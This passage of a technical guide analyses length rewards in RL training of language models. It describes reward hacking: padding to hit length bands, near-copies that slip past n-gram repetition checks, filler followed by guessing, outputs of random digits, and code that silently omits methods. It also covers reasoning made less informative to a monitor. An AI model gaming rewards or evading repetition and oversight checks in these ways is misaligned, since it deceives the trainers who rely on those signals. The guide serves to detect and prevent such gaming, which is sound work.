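3. Set the band at 25% either side of the request, and never less than 150 words either side. Here it runs from 600 to 1,000 words, where S = 1.
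4. Let S fall in straight lines, like those in *LongWriter-Zero*, to 0 at half the lower edge and at twice the upper edge. Here those points are 300 and 2,000 words.
5. Let the gate g be 0 for stories with C up to 0.3 and 1 for those with C of 0.5 or more, rising in a straight line in between.
6. Calculate R = C + 0.1·g·S.
7. Subtract the group's mean reward, but don't divide by the standard deviation.

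The sanity limits are wide because a story that breaks them loses its whole reward. The band is much narrower, but a story that misses it loses at most 0.1. The gate's range should start near the lower end of the untrained generator's scores. If most of its stories score below 0.3, few can earn the length bonus, and the generator has little to learn from.

Between the sanity limits, the bonus is never below 0 or above 0.1. If one story's score is more than 0.1 higher than another's, then

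R₁ ≥ C₁ > C₂ + 0.1 ≥ R₂

and the better story gets the higher total whatever their lengths. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the order. The table shows five possible stories.

| Story | Words | C | g | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent but too long | 1,900 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Good, right length | 800 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Good but short | 450 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
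| Fair, right length | 800 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Poor, right length | 800 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |

Length decides between the first two stories, whose scores differ by 0.05. It can't lift the fair story above the excellent one.

Whether a difference of 0.1 is real depends on the judge. Rajendhran and colleagues had a model score 20 stories three times each. Repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 8.3 points on a 105-point version of their rubric. That is about 0.08 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so the gap between single scores for two equally good stories would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With a judge like this, a weight of 0.1 overrides only differences that one reading can't reliably detect. A trainer should repeat the test with the run's own judge. The same noise is the reason for the gate's width. An error of 0.08 in the score changes the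 bonus by at most 0.04, but with a sharp threshold the same error could change the bonus by the full 0.1.

The slopes determine how much reward padding can add. Below the band, the bonus rises from zero to its full value over 300 words, so each added word adds 0.00033. Padding a story from 500 to 600 words therefore adds 0.033. If padding a typical story lowers the judge's score by less than this, padding raises the total reward, and the trainer should lower the length term's weight or improve the judge.

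The last step keeps the length bonus's effect small when quality is equal. Suppose four stories each score 0.70 for quality, and three have 800 words while the fourth has 450. With the length bonus, their totals are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75. Subtracting the mean gives the short story an advantage of −0.04, but also dividing by the standard deviation would make it −1.73.

A weight this small may not bring enough stories into the band. If 30% are inside at the start, and we ignore the slopes and differences in quality, the formula for the best possible generator gives 54% with β = 0.1 and 98.5% with β = 0.02. For a trainer who needs more stories in the band, lowering β is therefore a better first step than raising λ, because raising λ gives up the guarantee about quality. However, lowering β also strengthens the effect of any bias in the judge and reduces variety.

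The guarantee is wrong for some requests. If a form accepts at most 1,000 words, a 1,100-word story can't be submitted, however good it is, so its total reward should be 0. The upper edge of the band is then a hard limit. Starting the slope at 900 words would encourage the generator to leave a margin below that limit.

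## How generators game length terms, and how to detect it

Published accounts of length gaming usually include the reward formula, so a trainer can calculate which outputs would have earned the most reward and compare them with what the generator wrote. In most of these cases, simple arithmetic would have been enough to predict the failure.

### Bonuses that rise with length

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, the third report of a project called STILL, tried several ways to make a model reason for longer about mathematics. One was a rising bonus:

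R = L/L_max + C

Here L_max is the maximum length, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bonus lengthened outputs more than the other methods did, but accuracy fell, even though the bonus is never more than 1 and a correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one. The researchers read samples and found that fewer outputs reached an answer before the limit.

Suppose that an output cut off at the limit counts as wrong. Its reward is 0, because it gets 1 for its length and −1 for being wrong. A finished answer that uses a tenth of the allowed length gets 1.1 if it is correct and −0.9 if it is wrong. If its chance of being correct is p, its average reward is 2p − 0.9, which is negative when p is below 45%. On a problem that the generator usually gets wrong, running out of space therefore gets a higher average reward than a short attempt. Padding a solution until just before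 the limit would get an even higher reward, but a slight overrun would cut off the answer.

Another method replaced the length bonus with min(A, 20)/20, where A counts words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". Outputs still grew, but accuracy didn't suffer in the same way. The cap limits the bonus a generator can get by scattering these words through its text, although twenty pointless uses of "wait" would still get the full bonus. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning should result from training on the task itself, and they recommend tracking the share of outputs that finish.

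Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tried three length terms in turn. Their models give yes-or-no verdicts on whether search queries and generated texts meet Netflix's guidelines, and human annotators supply the reference verdicts. Ordinary GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter model reason less and judge worse, so the researchers added a bonus that rose with every token. Next they tried a penalty for falling short of a target T:

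R = C + λ·min(0, L − T)

Finally, they gave a bonus only to correct answers shorter than the target:

R = C + λL if the answer is correct and L < T, otherwise C

The table shows the results for judging whether queries are sensitive. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1, here averaged over the two verdicts.

| Training | Mean tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 300 | 0.805 |
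| GRPO without a length term | about 170 | 0.749 |
| Rising bonus | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| Penalty below the target | about 990 | 0.760 |
| Gated bonus below the target | about 980 | 0.851 |

With the rising bonus, the generator wrote repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length. The F1 of 0.210 is worse than a coin toss would give, which suggests that many outputs contained no verdict. With the penalty, the generator wrote coherent filler until it reached the target and then guessed. The gated bonus produced outputs of almost the same length but much better verdicts, so these last two runs couldn't have been distinguished from a plot of length alone.

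Dong and colleagues credit the improvement to gating, which ties the length reward to correctness. But gating can still reward filler, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is often right, and a correct guess after 980 tokens of filler gets the same bonus as a correct verdict after 980 tokens of reasoning. Gating also raises the reward for being correct from 1 to nearly 1 + λT, which may explain part of the gain. The results don't show that the task needs 980 tokens, since the untrained model scored 0.805 with about 300 and the comparison includes only one target length.

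The average of 980 tokens is a sign of the reward's shape. The bonus rises with length until the output is one token short of the target, then disappears, so a correct answer receives the highest reward at that length. If the bonus had levelled off at 400 tokens, correct answers of 400 and 980 tokens would have received the same reward.

### A bonus for long wrong answers

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, started from the opposite problem. When they rewarded only correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew until it overran the limit, and training accuracy collapsed. They wanted the model to be brief when it could solve a problem and to keep thinking when it couldn't. Their cosine reward is

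R = r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

where r_start is the reward at zero length and r_end is the reward at the maximum. (The printed formula has these two in reverse order, and this version follows the listed settings.) For a correct answer, the reward falls from 2 to 1. For a wrong answer, it rises from −10 to 0. An output that hits the limit gets −10.

| Share of the maximum length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
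|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |

At first the cosine reward made length and training accuracy more stable and improved benchmark results. With more training, though, the generator began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which often introduces a new approach, became less common, so the extra length didn't come from trying more ideas.

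Lengthening a wrong answer from a quarter to three quarters of the maximum length raises its reward by 7.07, while lengthening a correct answer by the same amount lowers its reward by 0.71. If the extra text doesn't affect the answer, lengthening raises the average reward whenever the chance of being correct is below 10/11, or about 91%. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about half of the problems in MATH-500, so lengthening must have raised the average reward on a large share of its training problems. This fits the researchers' observation that the upward pressure on length was strongest when accuracy was low.

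They penalized repetition where it occurs. A program finds any run of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the output and subtracts 0.05 for each token in the later copy. A copied passage of 200 tokens loses 10 points in total, as much as a wrong answer can gain from length. They also discounted the penalty, so that each token is penalized mainly for repetition that follows soon after it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its size.

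Discounting the repetition penalty made outputs shorter and improved benchmark results. It requires an algorithm that can give different advantages to different tokens, which PPO can do and basic GRPO can't. Also discounting the reward for correctness lowered accuracy. With both discounts at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 57.8% when only the repetition penalty was discounted and 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

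The repetition penalty does not remove the incentive to pad. Narrowing the reward range for wrong answers to between −1 and 0 would weaken that incentive, because padding would then raise the expected reward only when the chance of being correct was below 50%. Giving every wrong answer the same reward would remove the incentive.

One variant that Yeo and colleagues tested also shows the limits of gating. Its reward for a correct answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, and wrong answers got 0. Length grew explosively even with the repetition penalty active, and the model became less able to finish within the limit. This bonus kept rising up to the maximum length, whereas the gated bonus in the Netflix study stopped at a target. A length bonus should therefore stop rising well below the maximum length, even if only correct answers can earn it.

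### Distance from a target as the only reward

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was

R = −|20 − L|

with L in characters and no reward for the summary itself. The run used groups of eight, β = 0.001 and a limit of 256 tokens per output. Before training had covered 1% of the data, the model was filling every output with random numbers up to the limit. All eight rollouts then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero. Only the KL penalty still affected the updates, and the reward stayed flat for the rest of the run.

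A 256-character output earns −236, which is worse than the −20 an empty one would have earned. The model probably settled on this output because the limit is in tokens but the reward counts characters. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 256 tokens of digits make 256 characters, whereas 256 tokens of English prose make more than 1,000. If most early outputs ran to the limit, switching to digits would have raised the reward from around −1,000 to −236. Once every rollout had switched, none stopped early, so training had no examples of the higher reward for doing so.

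The author suggests a lower limit, a larger model, a better prompt, a higher β or a judge that penalizes incoherent text, but reports no test of these. A lower limit wouldn't be enough, because 20 random digits would still earn the maximum reward of 0 under a 20-token limit. The first change should be to add a task reward, and the second should be to treat any output that doesn't end before the limit as a failure. Any rollout that does end would then stand out from its group.

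A length term can also push outputs below the range its designers intended. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), a model writes code that draws an image, and the length term favours shorter code until it is half as long as the reference code. The researchers expected the code to stop shrinking at that point, but in some runs it kept shrinking until it was unusable. Outputs may have fallen below the threshold because an update that makes the generator stop earlier on one prompt can also make it stop earlier on others.

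They tried a fixed reward of −1 for code below half the reference length. It was more stable to start the length term at a weight of 0.1 and increase it gradually, which gave the generator time to learn the drawing task before length counted for much. The run that ended with nine-token answers under the Kimi reward had also used the full weight from the start.

### Padding to get inside a band

A binary band can encourage padding even though it doesn't reward every token. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) used a binary band worth 1 point to train models that answer questions about charts. A correct answer also earned 1, so a short output could gain as much by reaching the lower edge of the band as by getting the answer right. *Chart-RVR*, an earlier version of the paper, describes outputs that made up the missing length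 with newlines or repetition. The researchers' version of GRPO never divides by a standard deviation below 1, so normalisation can't have magnified the length reward. The weight was too high for a term that newlines could satisfy. The researchers added the half reward at 100 tokens described earlier, but not counting blank space would be a more direct solution.

The tolerance band in *LongWriter-Zero* led to a subtler form of padding. A language model reads each request and estimates a suitable range of lengths. If the user asks for 3,000 words, the range is 2,700 to 3,300. Below that range, the length term is the word count divided by 2,700, so a 1,350-word essay gets half the length reward. For "no more than 2,000 words", the instructions for estimating the range set it at 1,800 to 2,000. A 1,350-word answer then gets only 0.75, even though it meets the user's limit, so the generator is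 rewarded for padding it.

Training separately normalises the length reward, the writing reward model's score, and a score for format and repetition, then averages the three advantages. Length therefore has as much weight as writing quality.

The final model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, which covers 1,200 writing requests. On Arena-Write, where a judge compares responses in pairs, it had an Elo rating of 1,447, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 1,343. But it had also received extra pretraining on books and articles, and without that the same recipe scored 8.12 and 1,221. Supervised training of the same base model on long texts gave 8.08 and 964, so the advantage of reinforcement learning was tiny on WritingBench but large on Arena-Write.

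The researchers built the writing reward model from the same model that judged Arena-Write, so the judge and the reward model may share biases. Human annotators also preferred the final model to DeepSeek-R1 and another strong model, though by smaller margins than an automatic judge did. Every run included the length term, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

The researchers also report that the generator sometimes inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages to meet the length requirement. Penalties for overlapping sentences and repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) did not prevent this.

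It is easy to see how small changes defeat an n-gram check. Suppose a ghost story contains this sentence:

"Mara heard the stairs creak behind her and she did not turn."

Two pages later, it contains this one:

"Mara heard the steps creak behind her but she dared not turn."

The sentences have nine of their twelve words in the same places but share no run of four words, so a check for repeated 4-grams would find nothing. The 40-token check that Yeo and colleagues used would be even easier to evade, since changing one token in every 40 is enough. A sentence-overlap check with a threshold of 80% would also miss the copy, because the sentences share only 75% of their words, while a threshold of 50% might flag many harmless sentences.

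A repetition penalty also trains the generator to repeat text in ways the check misses. For example, if exact copies lose reward and altered copies don't, training makes altered copies more likely. *LongWriter-Zero* added another stage of repetition detection, which reduced the problem without eliminating it.

This case fits the earlier prediction that a tolerance band encourages padding up to its lower edge. But the paper doesn't report where outputs fell within their ranges, so the prediction is only partly tested. If the band caused the repeats, they should be most common in outputs just above the lower edge. If they are equally common in the middle of the range, the writing reward model is a more likely cause. That model had other weaknesses, since the generator also learned to raise its score with stock openings and impressive-sounding vocabulary.

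*LenGuard-GPC* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep outputs from crowding at the lower edge of the band by using a length bonus that slopes inside it. Tao, Wang and colleagues train a model to answer questions about several photographs of the same scene. Their reward includes a penalty, summed over tokens, based on how much the model's predictions change when it is given a hint. This penalty favours short outputs, so they expected a flat length bonus to leave most outputs just above the minimum length.

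The researchers' length bonus is zero below 160 tokens, jumps to 0.25 at 160, rises to 0.30 at 360, stays flat up to 768, and is zero beyond that. The slope adds 0.00025 per token, which outweighs the per-token penalty only if the predictions change by less than 0.05 per token on average. Adding the bonus raised accuracy on one benchmark from 33.5% to 36.1%, but the researchers didn't compare it with a flat bonus, so there is no evidence that the slope was responsible. On another benchmark, the trained model's outputs averaged 122 tokens, below the 160 at which the bonus starts. Reducing the per-token penalty would have addressed the cause of any crowding more directly than adding a second length incentive to offset that penalty.

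### What to log during training

The total reward is unreliable for detecting gaming, because it can rise while the work gets worse. The task reward and the length term should be plotted separately, before normalisation. In the STILL formula, for example, lengthening every output from 20% to 80% of the maximum length adds 0.6 to the average reward. A fall in accuracy of 25 percentage points would subtract only 0.5, so the total would still rise.

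The other measurements should be compared with a baseline from the starting generator, using the same prompts and output limit. They should also be split by prompt difficulty, since repetition on the hardest tenth of prompts may barely affect the average. Where there is no checker, the starting generator's average score on each prompt can serve as the measure of difficulty.

A fall in the share of outputs that end on their own before the length limit can be a sign of gaming. Mean length may not show this fall, because outputs that hit the limit can't get any longer.

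**Exact repeats.** Rajendhran and colleagues measure the share of repeated 4-grams in the whole story, the same share within a moving window of 64, and the share of duplicate lines. They penalize the whole-story share only above 8%, since ordinary stories repeat some phrases. The moving window is good at finding loops but can't find a second copy of an epilogue several pages later, so the whole-story share is worth keeping alongside it.

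*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses another measure of repetition, the length of the longest repeated passage as a share of the output. Repetition was high at the start of training with both a format-and-length reward and a correctness reward, mainly because of a formatting fault in which answer boxes piled up. The fault disappeared within about 15 steps, and repetition then stayed low in both runs. High repetition at the start of training may therefore be unrelated to the length term, and a length reward doesn't always lead to repetition.

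A text-embedding model can help detect paraphrased repeats. It turns passages into lists of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An evaluator can use these lists to compare each paragraph with all the earlier ones, then read the closest pairs. Refrains and deliberate echoes also score as similar, so the measure works better for flagging pairs to review than as an automatic penalty. To check a suspicious pair, the evaluator can delete the later passage and ask a reader whether the text has lost anything.

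**Crowding at an edge** can be detected by comparing the share of in-band outputs that are within 5% of either edge with the same share for the starting generator. A band on its own should leave the proportions inside it roughly unchanged, so a large increase near an edge means that training is pushing outputs towards it. When the band depends on the request, dividing each length by that request's edge allows results to be combined across requests.

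It helps to log the **share of outputs inside the band** separately for each type of request, because an average of 80% could hide a type for which every output misses.

The table lists the form of length term that each sign most often points to and the first thing to change.

| Sign | Likely form | Change first |
|---|---|---|
| Length reward rises, task reward falls, outputs grow | Rising bonus | Stop the bonus at a chosen length, well below the output limit |
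| Length reward rises, task reward falls, outputs shrink | Penalty on every token | Stop rewarding further cuts below an acceptable length |
| Fewer outputs finish | Rising bonus, or more reward for longer wrong answers | Treat unfinished outputs as failures and give them no length reward |
| More exact repeats, mainly on hard prompts | More reward for longer wrong answers | Give all wrong answers the same reward, then penalize repeated tokens if necessary |
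| More paraphrased repeats | Tolerance band with a slope below it | Lower the bottom edge or the weight |
| Outputs crowd the lower edge | Band set above the generator's usual length, or combined with a per-token penalty | Remove the penalty if there is one, otherwise lower the edge |
| Outputs crowd the upper edge | Bonus that rises up to a limit | Make the bonus flat from a much shorter length |
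| Almost no outputs are inside the band | Binary band | Widen it or add slopes |
| Every output hits the limit and earns the same reward | Distance term without a task reward | Add a task reward and treat unfinished outputs as failures |

The same sign can have more than one cause. A reward model that prefers long answers can also push outputs toward the upper edge of a flat band, and changing the band won't correct that preference. A short run with λ = 0 helps separate the causes. If the sign still appears, the length term isn't the main cause. A high share of groups with zero reward variance is also ambiguous, as noted earlier.

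When almost every output is inside a flat band and the task reward is still falling, raising the band's weight won't help. The trainer should look for padding that the task reward doesn't penalize, starting with outputs that would be too short for the band without the padding.

For stories, another way to discourage filler is to withhold the length reward from poor outputs, as the gate in the previous section does. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* applies a similar idea to the task reward, with a gate that reduces the credit for content when an output repeats itself, in addition to the loss for the repetition itself. However, the gate is only as reliable as its repetition check, and an exact-match check would miss altered copies.

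After changing the reward, the trainer should restart from a checkpoint saved before the sign of gaming appeared. Sinha and colleagues found that gaming usually began early in training and could cause a sudden collapse from which the generator never recovered. Saving checkpoints often during the first few hundred steps lets the trainer go back without repeating the whole run.

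## Measuring what a length term does to output quality

A length term changes how long the outputs are, and length by itself affects accuracy and readers' preferences. Suppose a generator writes 1,200-word stories before training and 800-word stories afterwards. If readers prefer the earlier stories, they may just like longer stories, or the writing may have got worse. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by comparing outputs of the same length, or by plotting quality against length for several versions of the generator.

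### Length–quality curves

The evaluator trains versions of the generator that differ only in the weight or limits of the length term, then plots each version's score against its average length to get a curve. One method beats another if it scores higher at the same length. ODIN's developers compared chat generators this way, and Arora and Zanette did the same for reasoning models. The table gives Arora and Zanette's results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five benchmarks, as percentages of the original model's accuracy and tokens.

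| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty (α = 0) | 98.9% | 86.1% |
| Penalty, α = 0.05 | 97.0% | 70.3% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 97.3% | 63.4% |
| Penalty, α = 0.2 | 95.9% | 51.6% |
| Penalty, α = 0.4 | 92.3% | 43.4% |
| O1-Pruner, another reinforcement learning method | 96.0% | 77.1% |
| Preference training on short and long correct answers | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Imitation of the shortest correct answers | 82.2% | 59.7% |

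O1-Pruner is more accurate than the strongest penalty, but it shortened the outputs far less. The fairer comparison is with α = 0.2, which matches O1-Pruner's accuracy with a third fewer tokens. Imitation is clearly worse, since the versions with the next shorter and next longer outputs both keep more than 95% of the original accuracy.

The first row shows why a length term should not be judged against the original model. Training without a penalty already cut tokens by 14%. Arora and Zanette traced this to dividing each rollout's loss by its length. In a separate test on three benchmarks, correcting the loss lowered the average reduction from 15.2% to 0.6%. The penalty at α = 0.05 therefore accounts for the drop from 86.1% to 70.3%, not the full drop from 100%.

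Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. Arora and Zanette trained only on mathematics but also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on logical deduction puzzles. Its accuracy on the puzzles was 39.0% without a penalty and 24.1% with α = 0.4. The same change lowered accuracy by about 9 points on MATH-500 and about 2 points on common-sense questions. Testing only on mathematics would have missed the loss on puzzles, though its size is uncertain because the puzzle result without a penalty varied by 9 points between seeds.

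Arora and Zanette also prove that their penalty preserves accuracy at the optimum. Even a long correct answer earns more than a wrong one, so moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones always raises the average reward. The proof assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt freely, which real updates can't do. In practice, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.7% without a penalty to 84.4% with α = 0.4.

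### Length-controlled win rates

Chat answers and stories have no accuracy score, so evaluators usually ask a judge which of two texts is better. Suppose a judge compares stories from a new generator and an old one on 200 prompts, with these results:

| Pairs | Wins for the new generator | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| New story is 300 words longer | 104 of 160 | 65% |
| Both stories have the same length | 16 of 40 | 40% |
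| All pairs | 120 of 200 | 60% |

The new generator wins overall, but it wins only 40% of the 40 pairs in which the lengths match, so the judge seems to prefer it for its extra words. That 40% has a standard error of about 8 points because the sample is small, and the prompts on which the lengths happened to match may differ from the rest.

Regression makes better use of the data, because it can learn from pairs with any difference in length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark of 805 chat instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the regression predicts the chance that the evaluated model wins:

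P(win) = logistic(quality + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + instruction)

In this formula, logistic is the function written σ in Arora and Zanette's penalty, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from added length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

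In the story example, the two stories differ by 300 words in 160 pairs and have equal length in 40, so s = 120 and tanh(300/120) = 0.99. Without an instruction term, the best fit has a quality of −0.41 and φ = 1.04. A longer story wins with probability logistic(−0.41 + 1.03) = 65%, and one of equal length with probability logistic(−0.41) = 40%. With only two length differences, the regression just reproduces the table. It becomes useful when lengths vary continuously and few pairs have exactly equal lengths.

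Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

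The method works with any judge, although these models are old. The correction removed almost all of the variation for Mixtral but much less for Claude 2.1, whose detailed answers may have been better. Across models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

An instruction about length can still change the length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model trained to obey such instructions had a rate between 23% and 29%, depending on the length requested. The researchers prefer to state a length in the prompt so that it is clear how long an answer should be. That works only if both generators follow the request. The 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette started from wrote 3,435 tokens on average when they asked for fewer than 256, and 3,815 when they asked for fewer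 than 4,096.

More seriously for this purpose, the correction can overrate a generator that barely answers difficult prompts. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Restricting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A generator trained with a length penalty may well produce this pattern by itself, with full answers to easy prompts and very short answers to hard ones.

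The raw win rate is worth reporting alongside the length-controlled one. If a length term was meant to remove padding and did so, part of the improvement is the shorter length itself, which the length-controlled win rate excludes.

### The best average length for reasoning

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, plotted accuracy against length for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They used the *DAPO* recipe without its penalty for overlong outputs and set a maximum of about 16,000 tokens.

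On the first model they compared five methods. Two have no length term and differ only in whether they average the loss as the original GRPO does or as *DAPO* does. The other three are Arora and Zanette's penalty, DRPO, and a method called ALP, whose reward is

R = C − λL · max(p, 1/G)

where p is the share of correct rollouts for the prompt and G is the group size. ALP charges λ per token on a problem that the generator always solves and half as much on one that it solves half the time. For the other two models, and for a test on code with the first, they used only ALP and the *DAPO* loss without a length term. They also tried GFPO, which filters rollouts by length, but couldn't reproduce its shortening effect.

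In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and the version without a length term scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed the same pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks and both code benchmarks. The evidence from Qwen3-1.7B is weaker because its version without a length term matched or slightly exceeded the best ALP result.

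Every version of a model was trained for the same number of steps on a given kind of task. The versions with long outputs might have needed more steps to reach their best accuracy, which would make the decline look larger than it is. The experiment also didn't test any length bands. The lengths around the peak are a reasonable first guess for a band's range, but trainers would need to find the peak for their own model and task, because the best penalty strength varied between models and methods.

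To explain the decline, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most frequent one, the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that differ from the mode. Suppose two generators answer two problems ten times each. The generator with short outputs solves the first problem 9 times. On the second, it gives the right answer 3 times and the same wrong answer 5 times. The generator with long outputs solves the first problem 7 times and the second 4 times, and its wrong answers are all different.

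| Measure | Short outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a sample | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 30% | 45% |

The trained models behaved in much the same way. Mode accuracy, or how often the most common answer was right, kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or was falling. In the long versions, individual samples scattered more widely around the most common answer. Leakage was also high in most of the shortest versions, but because those models gave no consistent answer, right or wrong.

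The best length therefore depends on how people will use the generator. A length near the peak is best for someone who takes a single answer, but someone who takes a majority vote over many answers may do better with longer outputs, even though they use more tokens. In the example, using the same number of tokens to get more votes from the short-output generator wouldn't match the longer outputs' accuracy, because extra votes only make its majority answer to the second problem more likely to be wrong.

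A trainer repeating this measurement should count unfinished outputs separately, since an output with no answer also falls outside the mode. Stories have no modal answer, but two story generators can likewise have the same average score while one produces far more failures, so the share of poor outputs is worth measuring alongside the average.

### Side effects on other tasks

In early 2026, two researchers looked for changes that a mathematics benchmark wouldn't reveal. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward,

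R = C(1 − α·σ(z))

which penalizes correct answers that are long for their group. Like Arora and Zanette, they didn't divide by the standard deviation. They repeated some of the tests on Nemotron Nano 8B, which they trained themselves, and on the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette had trained. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, and at the strongest setting Qwen3-4B's outputs shrank to about 15% of their original length.

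The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, the model was right in 84%. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found nothing. It chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as shortened its wording. When prompted to work step by step, the model went back to checking each word.

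The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, and it comes from one text with one error. It is also measured against the original model, not a version trained with α = 0, so it isn't certain that the length penalty caused the change.

In a second test, each task asked the model to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete revised code. The most heavily penalized version, which had 60 further steps at α = 0.6, did much worse on two of these tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to the method it had moved, but often left out everything after that.

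None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need one, the model's performance recovered fully. They call this a nuanced kind of laziness, because the model did all the work that required thought. A user who pasted the result into a program would still have lost several methods. A judge model couldn't predict the omission from the reasoning, so the only reliable way to catch it is to check the finished code.

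The researchers also sent the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. With the penalty, curt refusals became more common in all three models, by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in Arora and Zanette's model and 3 in Nemotron. Refusals with an explanation became rarer. The share of requests the models complied with changed little and in no consistent direction. Losing the explanation may not matter for fraud, but an explanation can help a user whose request was harmless and badly worded.

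Finally, a judge compared answers to 100 real chat prompts from model versions trained with α = 0.4 and α = 0. It checked for confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone and the wrong amount of information, and found no clear difference. A sample of 100 can rule out only large changes, so the test would probably have missed a rise in one of these faults from 10% of answers to 15%.

### Openness about hints

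The same researchers disagree with Arora and Zanette about whether length penalties make reasoning less faithful, meaning less explicit about what actually determined the answer. Both groups used multiple-choice questions, which a model answers once without help and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would state this.

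In a later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette counted reasoning as faithful if it contained keywords such as "Stanford" or "professor", and found that faithfulness fell as the penalty grew stronger. When they instead had a model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer, faithfulness rose. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, decides to think independently and then chooses the professor's option is faithful by the first measure but not the second.

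The choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. When the researchers applied the keyword approach to Arora and Zanette's models, their results matched the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

They then checked whether the change in length alone explained the increase, since shorter reasoning was often more faithful even before training. Suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of its short outputs and 20% of its long ones, and a fifth of its outputs are short. Its overall rate is 24%. If training raises the share of short outputs to 70% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%. If the trained model's actual rate is 44%, the change in length explains half of the increase. In the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, this calculation left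 about 59% of the increase unaccounted for, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for it.

I would use both measures. A bare mention can help someone looking for signs that the prompt influenced the answer, but someone who wants to know why the model chose its answer needs the admission. If mentions become rarer while admissions become more common, the model is producing less reasoning that mentions the hint without admitting to using it. Both measures cover only questions on which the model switched its answer, and a length penalty could change which questions those are.

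### Reading and monitoring shortened reasoning

Arora and Zanette give examples that show how a penalty can make reasoning easier to read but less informative. One problem is to find how many more euros than pounds a traveller gets if she changes half of her 300 dollars into each currency. With α = 0.2, the model calculates both amounts in its reasoning and subtracts them. With α = 0.4, the reasoning is three short sentences that list the steps, which are to calculate the amounts, convert them and find the difference, without any numbers. The calculation appears only in the answer that follows.

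A monitor that read only the second version's reasoning would learn almost nothing about how the model reached 22. One example can't show how common this is, but separate length curves for the reasoning and the answer would help.

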